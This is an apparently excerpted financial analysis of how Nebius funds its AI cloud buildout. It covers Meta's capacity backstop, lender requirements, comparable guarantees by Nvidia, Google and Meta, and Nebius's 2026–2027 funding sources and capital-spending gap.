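Borrowing against the dedicated capacity should work much like the July loan, since Meta will pay for that capacity every month. Borrowing against the backstop capacity is harder because Nebius plans to sell it to other customers. Futurum's *Nebius Q1 FY 2026 Earnings Show AI Cloud Capacity Scaling* reported a general plan to fund more capacity by borrowing against the Meta and Microsoft contracts. Boroditsky went further in May, arguing in remarks quoted by MBI Deep Dives that Meta's commitment "will likely allow us to finance the clusters" on attractive terms, while Nebius sells them to cloud customers at potentially higher prices.

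Meta's promise can support a loan if it reliably brings in money when the cloud customers do not. A mortgage lender similarly insists on fire insurance, even though neither the lender nor the homeowner hopes to use it. Lenders to other AI computing projects have also relied on larger companies' guarantees.

Suppose the hypothetical cluster yields $75 million a year at Meta's price and $110 million at the price cloud customers pay. If lenders treat the backstop as equal to a dedicated contract, they lend $221 million and collect $53.6 million a year. Nebius keeps $56.4 million a year while the cloud customers stay, or $21.4 million if Meta takes the cluster.

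Without the backstop, lenders would mostly count income already under contract. At 2 times cover and 12%, a cloud customer with a two-year contract would support a loan of $93 million. The same customer on a five-year contract would support $198 million, not far below the $221 million. The backstop would therefore help Nebius borrow mainly by covering the years after its shorter cloud contracts end.

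Prepayments have made borrowing less urgent. By the third quarter of 2026, prepayments on qualifying deals exceeded the related capital expenditure. Nebius doesn't need a construction loan for a cluster that its first customer has paid for in advance. It could still borrow against Meta's commitment for the later years and spend the money elsewhere, but it would already have received much of the income that would normally repay the loan in the first years.

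### What lenders would need from the backstop

A lender would want the right to enforce Meta's promise if Nebius failed. Meta made that promise to Nebius, Inc., which would have to transfer its rights to the borrowing subsidiary or pledge them to the banks. Service contracts often require the other party's consent for this. The banks would probably also ask Meta to pay into an account they control and to warn them before terminating the contract, so they had time to fix the problem. The public summary of it doesn't mention any such arrangement.

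In the filing, Nebius described the backstop as a single order that covers several clusters and is worth up to $15 billion in total. This is awkward for lenders, because a bank lending against one cluster would need to know how much of the $15 billion applied to that cluster. If the clusters together are worth more than $15 billion, Meta's payments for the others could use up the limit first. Nebius could avoid this by borrowing against all the covered clusters with one loan, though they may come online many months apart.

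Lenders would need Meta's price to be fixed, or at least to have a minimum. If the price fell with the market until the cluster yielded only $40 million a year, Nebius could not make the $53.6 million payment even if Meta bought all the capacity. Lenders would also need capacity to count as unsold again when a customer leaves. If Meta's duty ended once Nebius had found a first customer, the backstop would not protect lenders in the years after that customer left, when they would need it.

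Nebius and its banks may also disagree about when to sell to Meta. Suppose prices fall and other customers now pay enough to yield only $40 million a year. Nebius might want to wait for prices to recover, because once Meta takes the cluster, it probably keeps it until the five years end. The banks would rather have Meta's $75 million right away, because a recovery would bring them nothing beyond the payments they are already due.

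A loan agreement could settle this by requiring Nebius to sell to Meta when the expected cash from other customers drops below, say, 1.2 times the loan payments, or about $64 million a year. The agreement would have to allow for the delay before Meta starts paying. If three months passed between Nebius's notice and Meta's first payment, Nebius would need $13.4 million for loan payments in the meantime, plus the running costs of a cluster that might be empty. Lenders could ask Nebius to keep a reserve for this.

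Such a rule would make the loan safer but the option less valuable, because in a short slump Nebius might have to hand a cluster to Meta for several years when waiting would have earned it more. Nebius therefore probably can't get the cheapest possible loan and keep complete freedom over when to use the backstop.

Meta owes nothing for a cluster until it is running, so a bank that pays for construction would also have to rely on Nebius to finish the work. The delays of November 2026 make completion less certain. Loans on the backstop therefore seem most likely to follow the July pattern, with Nebius borrowing once the machines are in use.

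If lenders got all these terms, a loan on a backstop cluster could be safer than one on a dedicated cluster, because the lenders could collect from cloud customers first and from Meta if those customers left. If they got only some of the terms, the loan would probably fall between the two columns of the table. For example, at 1.6 times cover and 8% interest, the cluster would support a loan of $187 million, which keeps about 60% of the extra borrowing that a strong buyer allows.

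Boroditsky's claim is therefore plausible, and he was right to qualify it with "likely". The July loan provides little evidence for it, because the customer in that deal was already using and paying for the capacity.

### What the $40 billion consists of

In its July announcement, Nebius presented the loan as a model for much more borrowing. It said it had over $40 billion in contracted revenue from investment-grade customers such as Microsoft and Meta, in addition to the contract behind the loan. In August, Alonso spoke of about $40 billion of "committed backlog that we can borrow against".

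The firm contracts total less than that. Microsoft's contract and Meta's dedicated capacity come to between $29.4 billion and $31.4 billion. Meta's first contract should not count if it already secures the July loan, and even including its full $3 billion would raise the total to at most $34.4 billion.

With the full backstop, the two remaining contracts total $44.4 billion to $46.4 billion. Nebius had already earned part of the Microsoft money by July, which would bring the total closer to $40 billion. Kataria's outside count from June is similar. It puts long-term agreements at more than $45 billion, including the March deal at up to $27 billion, and subtracting Meta's first contract leaves more than $42 billion.

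The four large cloud deals of the second quarter can't easily explain the gap. They total a little over $4 billion, which is too little, and the two customers Nebius named, Reflection and Cohere, are AI start-ups rather than investment-grade companies.

Nebius's remaining performance obligations provide a better check. ServerNews put them at about $37.5 billion across all customers at the end of June. Subtracting the four cloud deals and what was left of Meta's first contract leaves at most about $31 billion for Microsoft, the dedicated capacity and everyone else. That is close to the total of the firm contracts and at least $9 billion short of "more than $40 billion".

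Remaining performance obligations had risen to only $38.7 billion by the end of September. Allowing for the $981 million of revenue Nebius earned during the quarter, new commitments added only about $2.2 billion. That leaves little room for a very large contract signed in early July, which could otherwise have explained this gap. The $40 billion therefore almost certainly includes most or all of the backstop, though Nebius has not published a breakdown.

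The backstop is a real commitment, but the July announcement's phrase "contracted revenue from investment-grade customers" describes it loosely. Nebius intends to earn that money from cloud customers, many of which have no investment-grade rating. Alonso also said that the additional commitments were "at similar terms" to the July loan. Similar terms are reasonable for the Microsoft contract and the dedicated capacity once they are running, but the backstop is riskier for lenders.

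The $40 billion is also revenue, and Nebius can borrow only part of that amount. If Meta's first contract secures the July loan, the banks lent about 26% of the contract's original value. At that ratio, the $29.4 billion of firm contracts would support about $7.6 billion of loans, and the full backstop would raise this to $11.5 billion. In August, Nebius expected capital expenditure of $20 billion to $25 billion in 2026 alone. If banks wait until clusters are running, as they did in July, Nebius could not borrow against Meta's dedicated capacity until 2027.

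## Similar guarantees in other AI computing deals

In 2025, three large technology companies made promises that resemble Meta's backstop. Nvidia agreed to buy unsold capacity from CoreWeave, an American neocloud larger than Nebius. Google guaranteed rent that Fluidstack, an AI cloud company, owes to TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, two bitcoin miners that had begun building AI data centers. Meta promised to compensate the investors in Hyperion, a data center campus in Louisiana, if Meta leaves and the site has lost too much value.

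| | Nvidia for CoreWeave | Google for Fluidstack | Meta for Hyperion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | CoreWeave has capacity its customers don't use | Fluidstack stops paying rent or becomes insolvent | Meta leaves and the site is worth less than agreed |
| Ceiling | Initial value of $6.3 billion | About $6.2 billion across three sites | About $28 billion, falling over time |
| Duration | Until April 2032 | 10-year leases at the first two sites | First 16 years of operation |
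| Guarantor's reward | Computing capacity, and indirectly chip sales | Rights to buy shares for almost nothing | Freedom to leave every four years |
| Debt that followed | None tied to this order alone | About $6.2 billion at 7.125% to 7.75% | About $26 billion |

### Nvidia and CoreWeave

The nearest precedent is Nvidia's September 2025 order with CoreWeave, placed under an agreement the two companies made in April 2023. Nvidia must buy any capacity that CoreWeave's customers do not use, according to Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). CoreWeave can therefore sell capacity to other customers at market prices and sell the rest to Nvidia, much as Nebius can with Meta.

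Nvidia's promise ends on a fixed date, while Meta's lasts five years from the day each cluster goes live. A cluster that CoreWeave opens in April 2029 would have three years of protection. But Nvidia's promise seems to apply to CoreWeave's capacity in general, while Meta's applies only to certain clusters. Spread evenly, $6.3 billion comes to a little under $1 billion a year, about a third of the most Meta could owe Nebius. The $6.3 billion is described as "initial," so it is unclear whether it is a ceiling.

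Nvidia has a motive to offer such guarantees that Meta lacks, because it sells the chips. A megawatt of capacity costs Nebius about $40 million to build, including about $32 million for GPUs. If Nvidia keeps 70% of the GPU spending as gross profit (an assumed figure), it earns $22.4 million before the cluster has any customers. If Nvidia had promised to rent that megawatt for five years at $15 million a year, and the market price was $10 million throughout, it would overpay by $25 million. Its chip profit would offset $22.4 million of that, whereas Meta would have no chip profit to offset the same loss.

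This reasoning works only if the guarantee leads to chip sales that Nvidia would not have made otherwise. In a shortage like the one in 2026, Nvidia could probably have sold the same chips to someone else. Nvidia instead justified the order by saying it guarantees that computing capacity will be in place when needed. Nvidia also owns shares in CoreWeave, so it has an investment to protect.

Meta is arguably a better guarantor than Nvidia for a neocloud worried about a slump in AI. Nvidia gets most of its revenue from data centers, so a slump would hurt Nvidia just as CoreWeave needed its money. Meta earned $55.0 billion of its $56.3 billion in revenue from advertising in the first quarter of 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator. But Meta would also have other large bills to pay in a slump, because at the end of March it had $237.67 billion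 of purchase commitments that it could not cancel, mostly for cloud capacity, servers and data centers.

### Google's guarantees for Fluidstack

TeraWulf signed its first two leases with Fluidstack in August 2025, for more than 200 megawatts at its Lake Mariner campus in upstate New York. It published the form of its contract with Google, so the terms are much clearer than those of Meta's backstop. TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025) shows that Google's duty begins when Fluidstack defaults on its rent or becomes insolvent. Google then has 30 days to check the facts and choose between two courses:

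- It can take over the lease, pay the overdue rent and become the tenant.
- It can let TeraWulf end the lease and pay a termination fee. In return it receives a stake in the TeraWulf subsidiary that holds the site, equal to the fee divided by the cost of developing it. A fee of $900 million on a $2 billion site would give Google 45%.

During the first six years, Google normally has to take over the lease. It can pay the fee instead only if the equipment on the site can draw less than half of an agreed amount of power. If Fluidstack has missed payments but is not insolvent, Google may postpone the choice by paying the rent itself while TeraWulf pursues Fluidstack for the money.

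Google has therefore insured TeraWulf against Fluidstack's failure, not against a weak market. If the price of computing halved and Fluidstack kept paying its rent, Google would owe nothing. If Fluidstack went bankrupt in a boom, Google would take over the lease at the old rent and might profit. Meta is unlikely to profit from its backstop in this way, since in a boom Nebius would sell the capacity to someone else.

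Google also received explicit payment in warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. TeraWulf gave Google warrants to buy 41 million shares at one cent each in return for guaranteeing $1.8 billion. When Fluidstack leased a third building, Google added $1.4 billion to the guarantee and received warrants on another 32.5 million shares, bringing its total stake to about 14%, as TipRanks' *TeraWulf announces Fluidstack expansion with 160 MW CB-5 lease* reported.

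Cipher Mining's deal gives a better idea of what such a guarantee costs. In September 2025, Cipher leased 168 megawatts at its Barber Lake site in Texas to Fluidstack, and Google backed $1.4 billion of the rent. Google received warrants on about 24 million shares, or 5.4% of Cipher, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Cipher Mining 168 MW, 10-year AI hosting agreement with Fluidstack*. Cipher also promised to make up the difference in shares or cash if the warrants were worth less than $430 million when Google could first exercise them. Two months later, the lease grew by 39 megawatts and the guarantee by $333 million, but the promised minimum rose only to $435 million, according to Cipher Mining's *Form 8-K* (2025).

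Google was thus sure of at least $435 million for guaranteeing $1.733 billion, or about 25%. At that rate, Meta would have received about $3.8 billion in Nebius shares for a $15 billion backstop. The comparison is very rough, because Google guarantees one young company's rent for a decade, while Meta's risk depends on the market as a whole. But it suggests that guarantees of this kind can be expensive.

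### What TeraWulf and Cipher borrowed

The guarantees were meant to help the owners borrow, and the owners did so within months. According to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership with Fluidstack*, the borrowers included a joint venture between TeraWulf and Fluidstack in Abernathy, Texas, for which Google backed another $1.3 billion of rent.

| Site | Google's guarantee | Notes sold | Interest rate |
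|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner (TeraWulf) | $3.2 billion | $3.2 billion | 7.75% |
| Barber Lake (Cipher) | $1.733 billion | $1.733 billion | 7.125% |
| Abernathy (TeraWulf and Fluidstack) | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion | 7.25% |

The rates and amounts come from *TeraWulf subsidiary prices $3.2 billion offering of senior notes* (2025), Davis Polk's *Cipher Compute $1.733 billion notes offerings and data center expansion* and Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Joint Venture Completes $1.3 Billion Senior Secured Notes Offering* (2025). At each site, the debt matches Google's guarantee, so the guarantee probably determined how much the owners could borrow. All the notes fall due in 2030. The first Lake Mariner leases were to start in 2026, so the notes fall due within the six years when Google would normally have to take over from Fluidstack.

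Investors placed more than $10 billion in orders for the $3.2 billion of Lake Mariner notes, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025). However, Moody's and Fitch rated the notes below investment grade, at Ba2 and BB respectively.

A likely reason for the low ratings is that Google guarantees nothing until the building is finished and the lease begins. Until then, the lenders must rely mostly on the owners. Google pledged its warrants to the lenders as extra security during construction, and Cipher agreed to add money if the notes and other funds did not cover the cost of finishing its site (*Cipher Mining completes $1.4 billion senior secured notes offering for Texas facility*, 2025).

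Meta's backstop leaves the same gap during construction. The miners' notes show that investors will sometimes finance construction anyway, at an interest rate above 7%. Nebius might therefore be able to borrow against the backstop before its clusters are ready, a possibility the July loan gave no evidence for. But the miners were mostly paying for buildings and power equipment, at $8 million to $10 million per megawatt in TeraWulf's case. Nebius also has to buy the chips, which cost far more and lose value sooner, so its lenders would stand to lose more if a cluster were late.

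TeraWulf's contract also includes a protection that lenders would want from Meta. If Google chooses to pay the termination fee, it must send the money directly to an account named in an agreement with the lenders, so TeraWulf cannot spend it on something else.

### Meta's guarantee for Hyperion

Meta gave an earlier guarantee in October 2025, when it set up a joint venture to own the Hyperion campus. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital hold 80% and Meta holds 20%, and the buildings and their power, cooling and network equipment will cost about $27 billion (Meta, 2025). Meta will rent the whole campus from 2029 on initial four-year leases, which it can renew for up to 20 years in total.

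The short leases are a problem for investors. Meta has committed to $12.31 billion of rent for the initial terms, less than half of what the campus costs to build. If it left in 2033, the owners would have to find another tenant for an enormous site designed around Meta's needs. Meta therefore gave a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if the property is worth less than an agreed amount when it leaves:

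payment = max(G − V, 0)

Meta guarantees a value for the campus that starts at about $28 billion and declines over time. If the campus is worth less than the guaranteed value when Meta leaves, Meta pays the difference. For example, if the guaranteed value has fallen to $24 billion by 2033 (an invented figure) and the campus is worth $15 billion, Meta pays $9 billion. If the campus is worth $26 billion, Meta pays nothing. Payment also depends on other conditions, which Meta has not specified.

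The formula is like the backstop's, except that it uses the price of a campus instead of a year's rent. Meta controls whether the Hyperion guarantee is triggered, because it owes nothing under the guarantee as long as it keeps renewing its lease, whereas Nebius probably decides whether the backstop is used.

The guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders for $26 billion of debt, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025). An investor's notes on the website invest24 list the debt as rated A+, with an interest rate 2.25 percentage points above that of US government bonds. If the rating is right, the debt is rated seven steps above the Lake Mariner notes. Google's credit is at least as strong as Meta's, so the difference probably comes from what each company promised. Meta is Hyperion's tenant and guarantor and manages the construction,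 while Google is backing a start-up in a building that a bitcoin miner has to finish. Lenders to Nebius would likewise look closely at both the terms of the backstop and Meta's credit.

Meta announced another data center venture, with the investment firm BlackRock, in July 2026. Its finance chief, Susan Li, said on Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026) that such partnerships let Meta reconsider its computing needs every four years, and that the value of its backstop falls over time. She was confident that Meta would find good uses for the capacity it was building in 2026 and 2027, but less sure about 2028 and beyond, for which it wanted the option to scale up or down.

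The promise to Nebius makes it harder for Meta to keep its options open, because Nebius could hand over capacity at any time from 2027 until 2032 or later. That period covers most of the years for which Meta wants this flexibility.

### An ordinary purchase from CoreWeave

On March 31, 2026, 18 days after signing with Nebius, Meta placed a conventional order with CoreWeave. Meta committed about $21 billion for reserved capacity, and the new part of the order runs until December 2032, according to CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026). CoreWeave must deliver the capacity and keep it available, and either company may end the agreement for cause.

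This is essentially a take-or-pay purchase, like Meta's dedicated capacity at Nebius. Suppose the price is $15 million per megawatt per year. If the market price rises to $25 million, CoreWeave forgoes $10 million per megawatt per year, and if it falls to $10 million, CoreWeave earns $5 million more than it would on the open market. With the backstop, Nebius gets the same protection if the price falls and can still sell at $25 million if it rises.

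The $21 billion also includes capacity that Meta bought by exercising an existing option with CoreWeave. This was a call option, the reverse of a put, which the buyer can use when prices rise and ignore when they fall. Meta therefore knew how to secure extra computing on terms that favored it, yet in the same month that it exercised this option, it gave Nebius one that favors the seller. However, Meta had negotiated the CoreWeave option under an earlier order, and Nebius may not have been willing to offer a call option in the tighter market of March 2026.

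### What is unusual about the promise to Nebius

Meta is a user of computing, and it has promised to pay for capacity that Nebius wants to rent to other companies. At Hyperion, it guaranteed a campus built for its own use. Nvidia profits from the chips in CoreWeave's clusters, and Google took a stake in the companies it helped. Meta has no known financial interest of this kind in Nebius's other customers, some of which may compete with it in AI. Nvidia's position differs from Meta's only in degree, though, since Nvidia also said it wanted the capacity.

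Nebius also keeps the gain if prices rise. CoreWeave has the same advantage under Nvidia's order, but TeraWulf and Cipher do not, because they collect an agreed rent regardless of the market price of computing.

Neither Nebius nor Meta has disclosed a fee or a grant of shares to Meta. In its quarterly report, Meta lists "contingent obligations to purchase up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity" over five years. These obligations may shrink if the provider can sell the capacity to others. Meta does not name the provider, but the amount, term and date fit the Nebius deal. Meta reports this amount separately from its $237.67 billion of firm commitments and does not mention receiving anything in return.

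The lack of disclosure is fairly good evidence against a large grant of shares. TeraWulf and Cipher both reported their warrants to the regulator, and Nebius could hardly have granted a comparable stake without telling its shareholders. The lack of disclosure is much weaker evidence against a discount on the dedicated clusters, because neither Nebius nor Meta would have to show one separately in its accounts.

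## How Nebius has funded its buildout since March 2026

Between March and October 2026, Nebius arranged about $19 billion from investors and banks. It also expects about $10 billion in customer prepayments for the year. None of the $19 billion is known to have been borrowed against Meta's March 2026 orders. If the deal has made financing easier so far, it has done so by raising investors' confidence in Nebius or through prepayments from Meta.

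| When | Source | Amount | Cost to Nebius | What the provider relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 10 | Nvidia | $2.0 billion | Rights to about 21 million shares | Nebius's share price |
| March | Convertible notes | $4.34 billion | 1.25% and 2.625% interest, possible new shares | Nebius's general credit and share price |
| April to June | Share sales | $2.8 billion | 12.7 million new shares | Nebius's share price |
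| July | Loan on one customer contract | $0.775 billion | SOFR plus 2.50% | GPUs and one customer's payments |
| August | Convertible notes | $5.75 billion | 0.50% and 4.50% interest, possible new shares | Nebius's general credit and share price |
| October | Citi loan | $3.5 billion | SOFR plus 2.75%, rising to 3.50% | Pledged assets and Nebius's ability to refinance |

### Nvidia and the March notes

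Nebius sold Nvidia $2 billion of warrants at $94.94 a share three days before it signed with Meta, according to Sterling in *Nebius says "well-funded" for AI race after closing $4.3 billion debt raise*. Nebius pays no interest on this money and never has to repay it, but existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company. By the second quarter, Nebius was selling shares at an average of $224. At that price, it could have raised the same $2 billion with 9 million shares instead of 21 million.

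Nvidia invested in Nebius before the Meta deal was announced, so the announcement can't have persuaded it to invest. Nvidia may have known about the talks, since Meta's dedicated clusters will run on its chips, but it had a reason to support Nebius anyway, because Nebius buys its GPUs. If GPUs make up about 80% of Nebius's capital expenditure, as Volozh said in 2025, Nebius will spend more than $21 billion on them in 2026, over ten times what Nvidia invested.

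The March convertible notes are more closely linked to the Meta deal. Nebius announced the deal on Monday, March 16, and said the next day that it wanted to raise $3.75 billion to finance its core AI cloud (Sterling, 2026). By Wednesday it had increased the sale to $4 billion, split between notes due in 2031 and 2033 (Nebius, 2026). Additional notes brought the total to $4.34 billion.

The interest on these notes is only about $80 million a year because the buyers can also exchange them for shares. BriefGlance's *Nebius Group Raises $4 Billion in Upsized Convertible Note Offering* puts the exchange price at 55% to 57.5% above the share price when Nebius priced the notes. Sterling puts it at about $223, roughly 90% above that Friday's close of $117.62. Both can be right if the shares fell by about a sixth between the pricing and that close. At $223, the notes would convert into about 19 million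 new shares.

Tom Blackwell, Nebius's chief communications officer, said afterwards that the company was "well-funded" for its 2026 spending plan, then $16 billion to $20 billion. The plan has since grown to about $27 billion, and Nebius has arranged another $12.8 billion in funding from investors and banks.

### More shares and more notes

Nebius made its second-quarter share sales through an at-the-market program, which lets a company sell new shares gradually on the stock exchange at the current price. It had 12.3 million shares left to sell under the program at the end of June. Finance chief Dado Alonso called the program an option rather than a commitment.

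In August, two weeks after reporting its second-quarter results, Nebius sold more convertible notes than it had in March. It raised $5.75 billion, up from the $4.5 billion it first proposed, according to Morgan Lewis (2026). The notes due in 2030 pay 0.50% and those due in 2034 pay 4.50%, according to Latham (2026), the law firm that advised the initial buyers. The longest notes sold in March pay 2.625%, so investors may have wanted more interest for lending long term, though the conversion terms also affect the comparison.

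Nebius also agreed to exchange $800 million of older notes for shares, as The Energy Mag's *Nebius Upsizes Convertible Note Sale to $5 Billion for AI Buildout* reported. The exchange reduced its debt but increased its share count. Getting noteholders to convert cost Nebius $49.5 million in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期、明年资本开支指引超400亿美元，难缓AI支出融资担忧* (2026).

Together, the two note sales and the share sales raised $12.9 billion, about two-thirds of the $19 billion. None of this money depends on a particular customer's payments. The investors expect Nebius as a whole to succeed, and the Meta deal is one of several reasons to expect that. By August they also knew that prices were rising and that Nebius had signed four cloud contracts averaging more than $1 billion each.

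### Who pays in advance

Prepayments are Nebius's largest source of money in 2026. Nebius expected more than $9 billion in August and about $10 billion in November. Prepayments carry no interest, but Nebius receives no new cash when it later provides the computing.

Nebius hasn't published how much each customer prepays. In March, Blackwell said Nebius would fund 60% of its growth from customer prepayments, "largely Microsoft and Meta", in Sterling's paraphrase. This is the best evidence that Meta pays some of its fees early. The 60% may include prepayments for Meta's first contract, but Nebius had finished delivering that contract's capacity by early February. Any Meta prepayment that arrived later would most likely be for the March 2026 orders.

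The 60% figure suggests that the new deal changed little in the 2026 plan. In February, before the deal, Nebius's managers had already said that cash, operations and customers' commitments together covered about 60% of the money needed for the year. Blackwell's figure may be the same one, loosely described. Since the spending plan had not changed, the share should have risen if the March orders had brought in billions of extra dollars for 2026.

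The second-quarter cloud contracts probably explain only part of the year's prepayments. The four deals are worth a little over $4 billion in total and have a payback time of 22 months. This implies capital expenditure of about $2.4 billion if they run for three years, or $3.7 billion if they run for two. Customers paid 50% to 60% of that expenditure in advance, or between $1.2 billion and $2.2 billion. Smaller cloud customers also prepaid, but Microsoft and Meta probably supplied a large part of the rest.

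Nebius has signed more than $12 billion of new contracts since the start of the third quarter, and its shareholder letter lists Databricks, Datadog, Palantir and Snowflake among the companies that signed multi-year agreements for the first time, 金融界 reported. Prepayments on qualifying third-quarter deals exceeded the related capital expenditure, but the forecast for 2026 rose by less than $1 billion. Much of that money will therefore probably arrive in 2027, when Nebius expects $17 billion to $20 billion of prepayments.

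### The Citi loan

In August, Alonso said that Nebius had almost no corporate-level debt and could raise more money by borrowing at that level. In October, Nebius took out a $3.5 billion loan from Citi. The loan is due after 364 days, and its interest rate starts at 2.75 percentage points above SOFR and rises to as much as 3.50 points above it, according to Morningstar's *Nebius Shares Down on $3.5 Billion Loan for Data Centers, GPUs* (2026). An increase to 3.50 points would add about $26 million a year in interest on the full amount.

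Nebius described the loan as "senior secured", so Citi has a claim on pledged assets. The announcement, as reported by Morningstar, does not name the assets or a customer contract. Lenders often secure general corporate loans against substantially all of the borrower's assets. That would fit this loan's broad purposes, which include data center development and GPU purchases.

Citi's loan depends more on Nebius's own finances than the July loan does. One customer's monthly fees repay the July lenders, who rely little on the parent company's finances, according to The Energy Mag. The $3.5 billion that Nebius must repay Citi by about October 2027 is more than the revenue it expects for all of 2026. Nebius will probably need new lenders or investors to repay it, and the rising interest rate gives it a reason to do so early.

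If Nebius can't refinance, Citi can claim the pledged assets, but it might have to sell them in a market where other neoclouds are also short of money. That risk helps explain why Citi charges more for a one-year loan than the July lenders charge for a loan of more than four years. Market conditions had also worsened by October, so the July contract can't account for the whole difference.

The Citi loan could also make it harder to borrow against Meta's orders. Nebius, Inc. holds the agreement with Meta. If that company is one of Citi's borrowers and has pledged everything it owns, Citi would have to release its claim before other banks could lend against the Meta orders alone. Lenders often agree to such releases when the new loan repays the old one.

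Nebius may well plan to repay Citi by borrowing against the $12 billion of dedicated capacity in the Meta contract. If it borrowed the same share of the contract's value as it probably did in July, about 26%, the loan would be about $3.1 billion, nearly enough to repay Citi. Deliveries to Meta should start in early 2027, but some of the clusters will not be running before the Citi loan falls due.

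### Spending in 2026 and 2027

Nebius's spending is growing too fast for its revenue to fund. It spent $15.43 billion on property, equipment and intangible assets in the first nine months of 2026, including $7.30 billion in the third quarter, according to ServerNews. To reach the $27 billion it now forecasts for the year, it would have to spend $11.6 billion in the fourth quarter.

That explains much of the need for the Citi loan. Nebius had $7.43 billion in cash at the end of September. The money it had received but not yet earned had risen by $7.83 billion since January, so at most about $2.2 billion of the year's $10 billion in prepayments was still to come. The cash, the remaining prepayments and the full Citi loan add up to $13.1 billion, about $1.5 billion more than the planned spending. Without the loan, Nebius would have been about $2 billion short, before counting cash from operations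 or any delay in paying suppliers.

Nebius plans capital expenditure of $40 billion to $45 billion in 2027. It expects prepayments and borrowing against contracts with investment-grade customers to cover 75% to 85% of that. The table shows an easy case and a hard case, both calculated from the company's ranges.

| 2027 plan | Easy case | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | $40 billion | $45 billion |
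| Share covered | 85% | 75% |
| Customer prepayments | $20 billion | $17 billion |
| Borrowing against contracts | $14 billion | $16.8 billion |
| Still to find | $6 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Still to find, including repayment of Citi | $9.5 billion | $14.7 billion |

In both cases, Nebius would have to borrow about 20 times as much against its contracts in one year as it did in July. At July's ratio of borrowing to contract value, its unused investment-grade contracts would support at most $11.5 billion in loans, even if lenders accepted the full backstop. To borrow $14 billion or more, Nebius would need banks to lend more per dollar of contract, or new contracts with investment-grade customers. Banks might also have to lend before the clusters are running.

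ServerNews also counts the company's own cash in the 75% to 85%, which would make the borrowing target easier to reach. Nebius expects revenue of $12 billion to $13 billion in 2027. At the third quarter's margin, that would bring in about $6 billion before interest, tax and depreciation. But some of that revenue will come from customers who have already paid, so the new cash will be less than that.

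Prior (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Plans $40-$45 Billion In 2027 Capital Spending*, wrote that Nebius had already secured commitments for 75% to 85% of this spending. But Prior quotes a weaker claim from Marc Boroditsky, the chief revenue officer, who said that this share was "covered" by prepayments Nebius was "already anticipating" and by an expectation of "some degree of asset-based financing". Both are forecasts, and a weaker market could reduce the prepayments and the financing.

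Nebius can also grow with less of its own money through what it calls its asset-light model. Partners pay for, build and run the data centers, while Nebius supplies the software and finds customers. Volozh said in August that the model was still at a very early stage.

### Credit markets in autumn 2026

An analyst on the August call said debt markets were volatile and borrowing had become more expensive. In the autumn, shares of CoreWeave, Oracle and other heavily indebted AI companies fell as investors expected the US Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, according to a ServerNews headline. CoreWeave's debt showed signs of strain. The company was paying 5.50 percentage points above SOFR on a repriced term loan, and insuring its debt against default for five years cost roughly 8.55% a year.

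Higher rates can raise Nebius's interest bill because the July and Citi loans are both tied to SOFR. Each percentage point adds as much as $43 million a year if Nebius has drawn the full amounts and not fixed the rate. In the third quarter, Nebius already paid $112.5 million in interest, more than twice its operating profit of $50.4 million.

Investors had become wary of new debt at Nebius as well. Its shares fell 7.3% to $158.89 on the day of the Citi loan, though they were up 90% for the year. They fell sharply with other AI stocks in the week before the November results, and closed at $128.64 after Nebius raised its spending forecast and reported data center delays. 金融界 wrote in its headline that the results did little to ease worries about how companies would finance AI spending.

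The lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money by selling shares. The 12.3 million shares left in the at-the-market program in June would have brought in about $2.8 billion at $224 each, but would bring in $1.6 billion at $128.64. Boroditsky said in November that Nebius might raise more money "if the debt markets get more reasonable" or conditions for selling shares improved.

### How much is due to the Meta deal

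By the time of its November results, Nebius had not announced any loan secured specifically on the March 2026 orders. Nebius secured the July loan on GPUs it had already deployed, which rules out Meta's dedicated clusters. The Meta agreement may be among the assets pledged for the Citi loan, but that loan doesn't run for the life of the contract and, as far as is known, doesn't depend on Meta's fees.

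The balance sheet supports this through the end of September. Nebius had $4.1 billion of long-term debt at the end of 2025. Adding the March and August notes and the July loan, then subtracting the $800 million of exchanged notes, gives about $14.2 billion. Nebius reported $14 billion, which leaves little room for another large long-term loan. A loan that closed after September would not show up here.

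The March notes are the funding most plausibly connected to the Meta deal. Nebius launched them the day after announcing the deal, and Blackwell said that contracts like Meta's could be "a very efficient source of capital" if structured well. But Nebius had raised almost $4.2 billion from convertible notes in 2025, mostly without help from Meta, and in March 2026 it also had Nvidia's new investment to show investors. It could probably have sold a similar amount of notes without the Meta deal, perhaps somewhat later or on worse terms.

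The $4.34 billion from those notes is about 15% of the roughly $29 billion that Nebius has arranged or expects from investors, banks and prepaying customers since March, counting the whole year's prepayments. Even if the deal were responsible for half of the money from the notes, that half would be only 7% or 8% of the total. Any prepayments on the March orders would add to the deal's contribution, and they could be worth more than its effect on the notes. But the unchanged 60% in the spring suggests that those prepayments weren't a large part of the original 2026 plan.

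The deal should matter more in 2027, when Meta's dedicated clusters start producing the monthly fees that banks lend against. Nebius will need those loans to fund its spending plan and repay Citi. If it can also borrow against the backstop, Nebius could raise about $7 billion from the deal at the July ratio, roughly half of the contract borrowing in the easy case.
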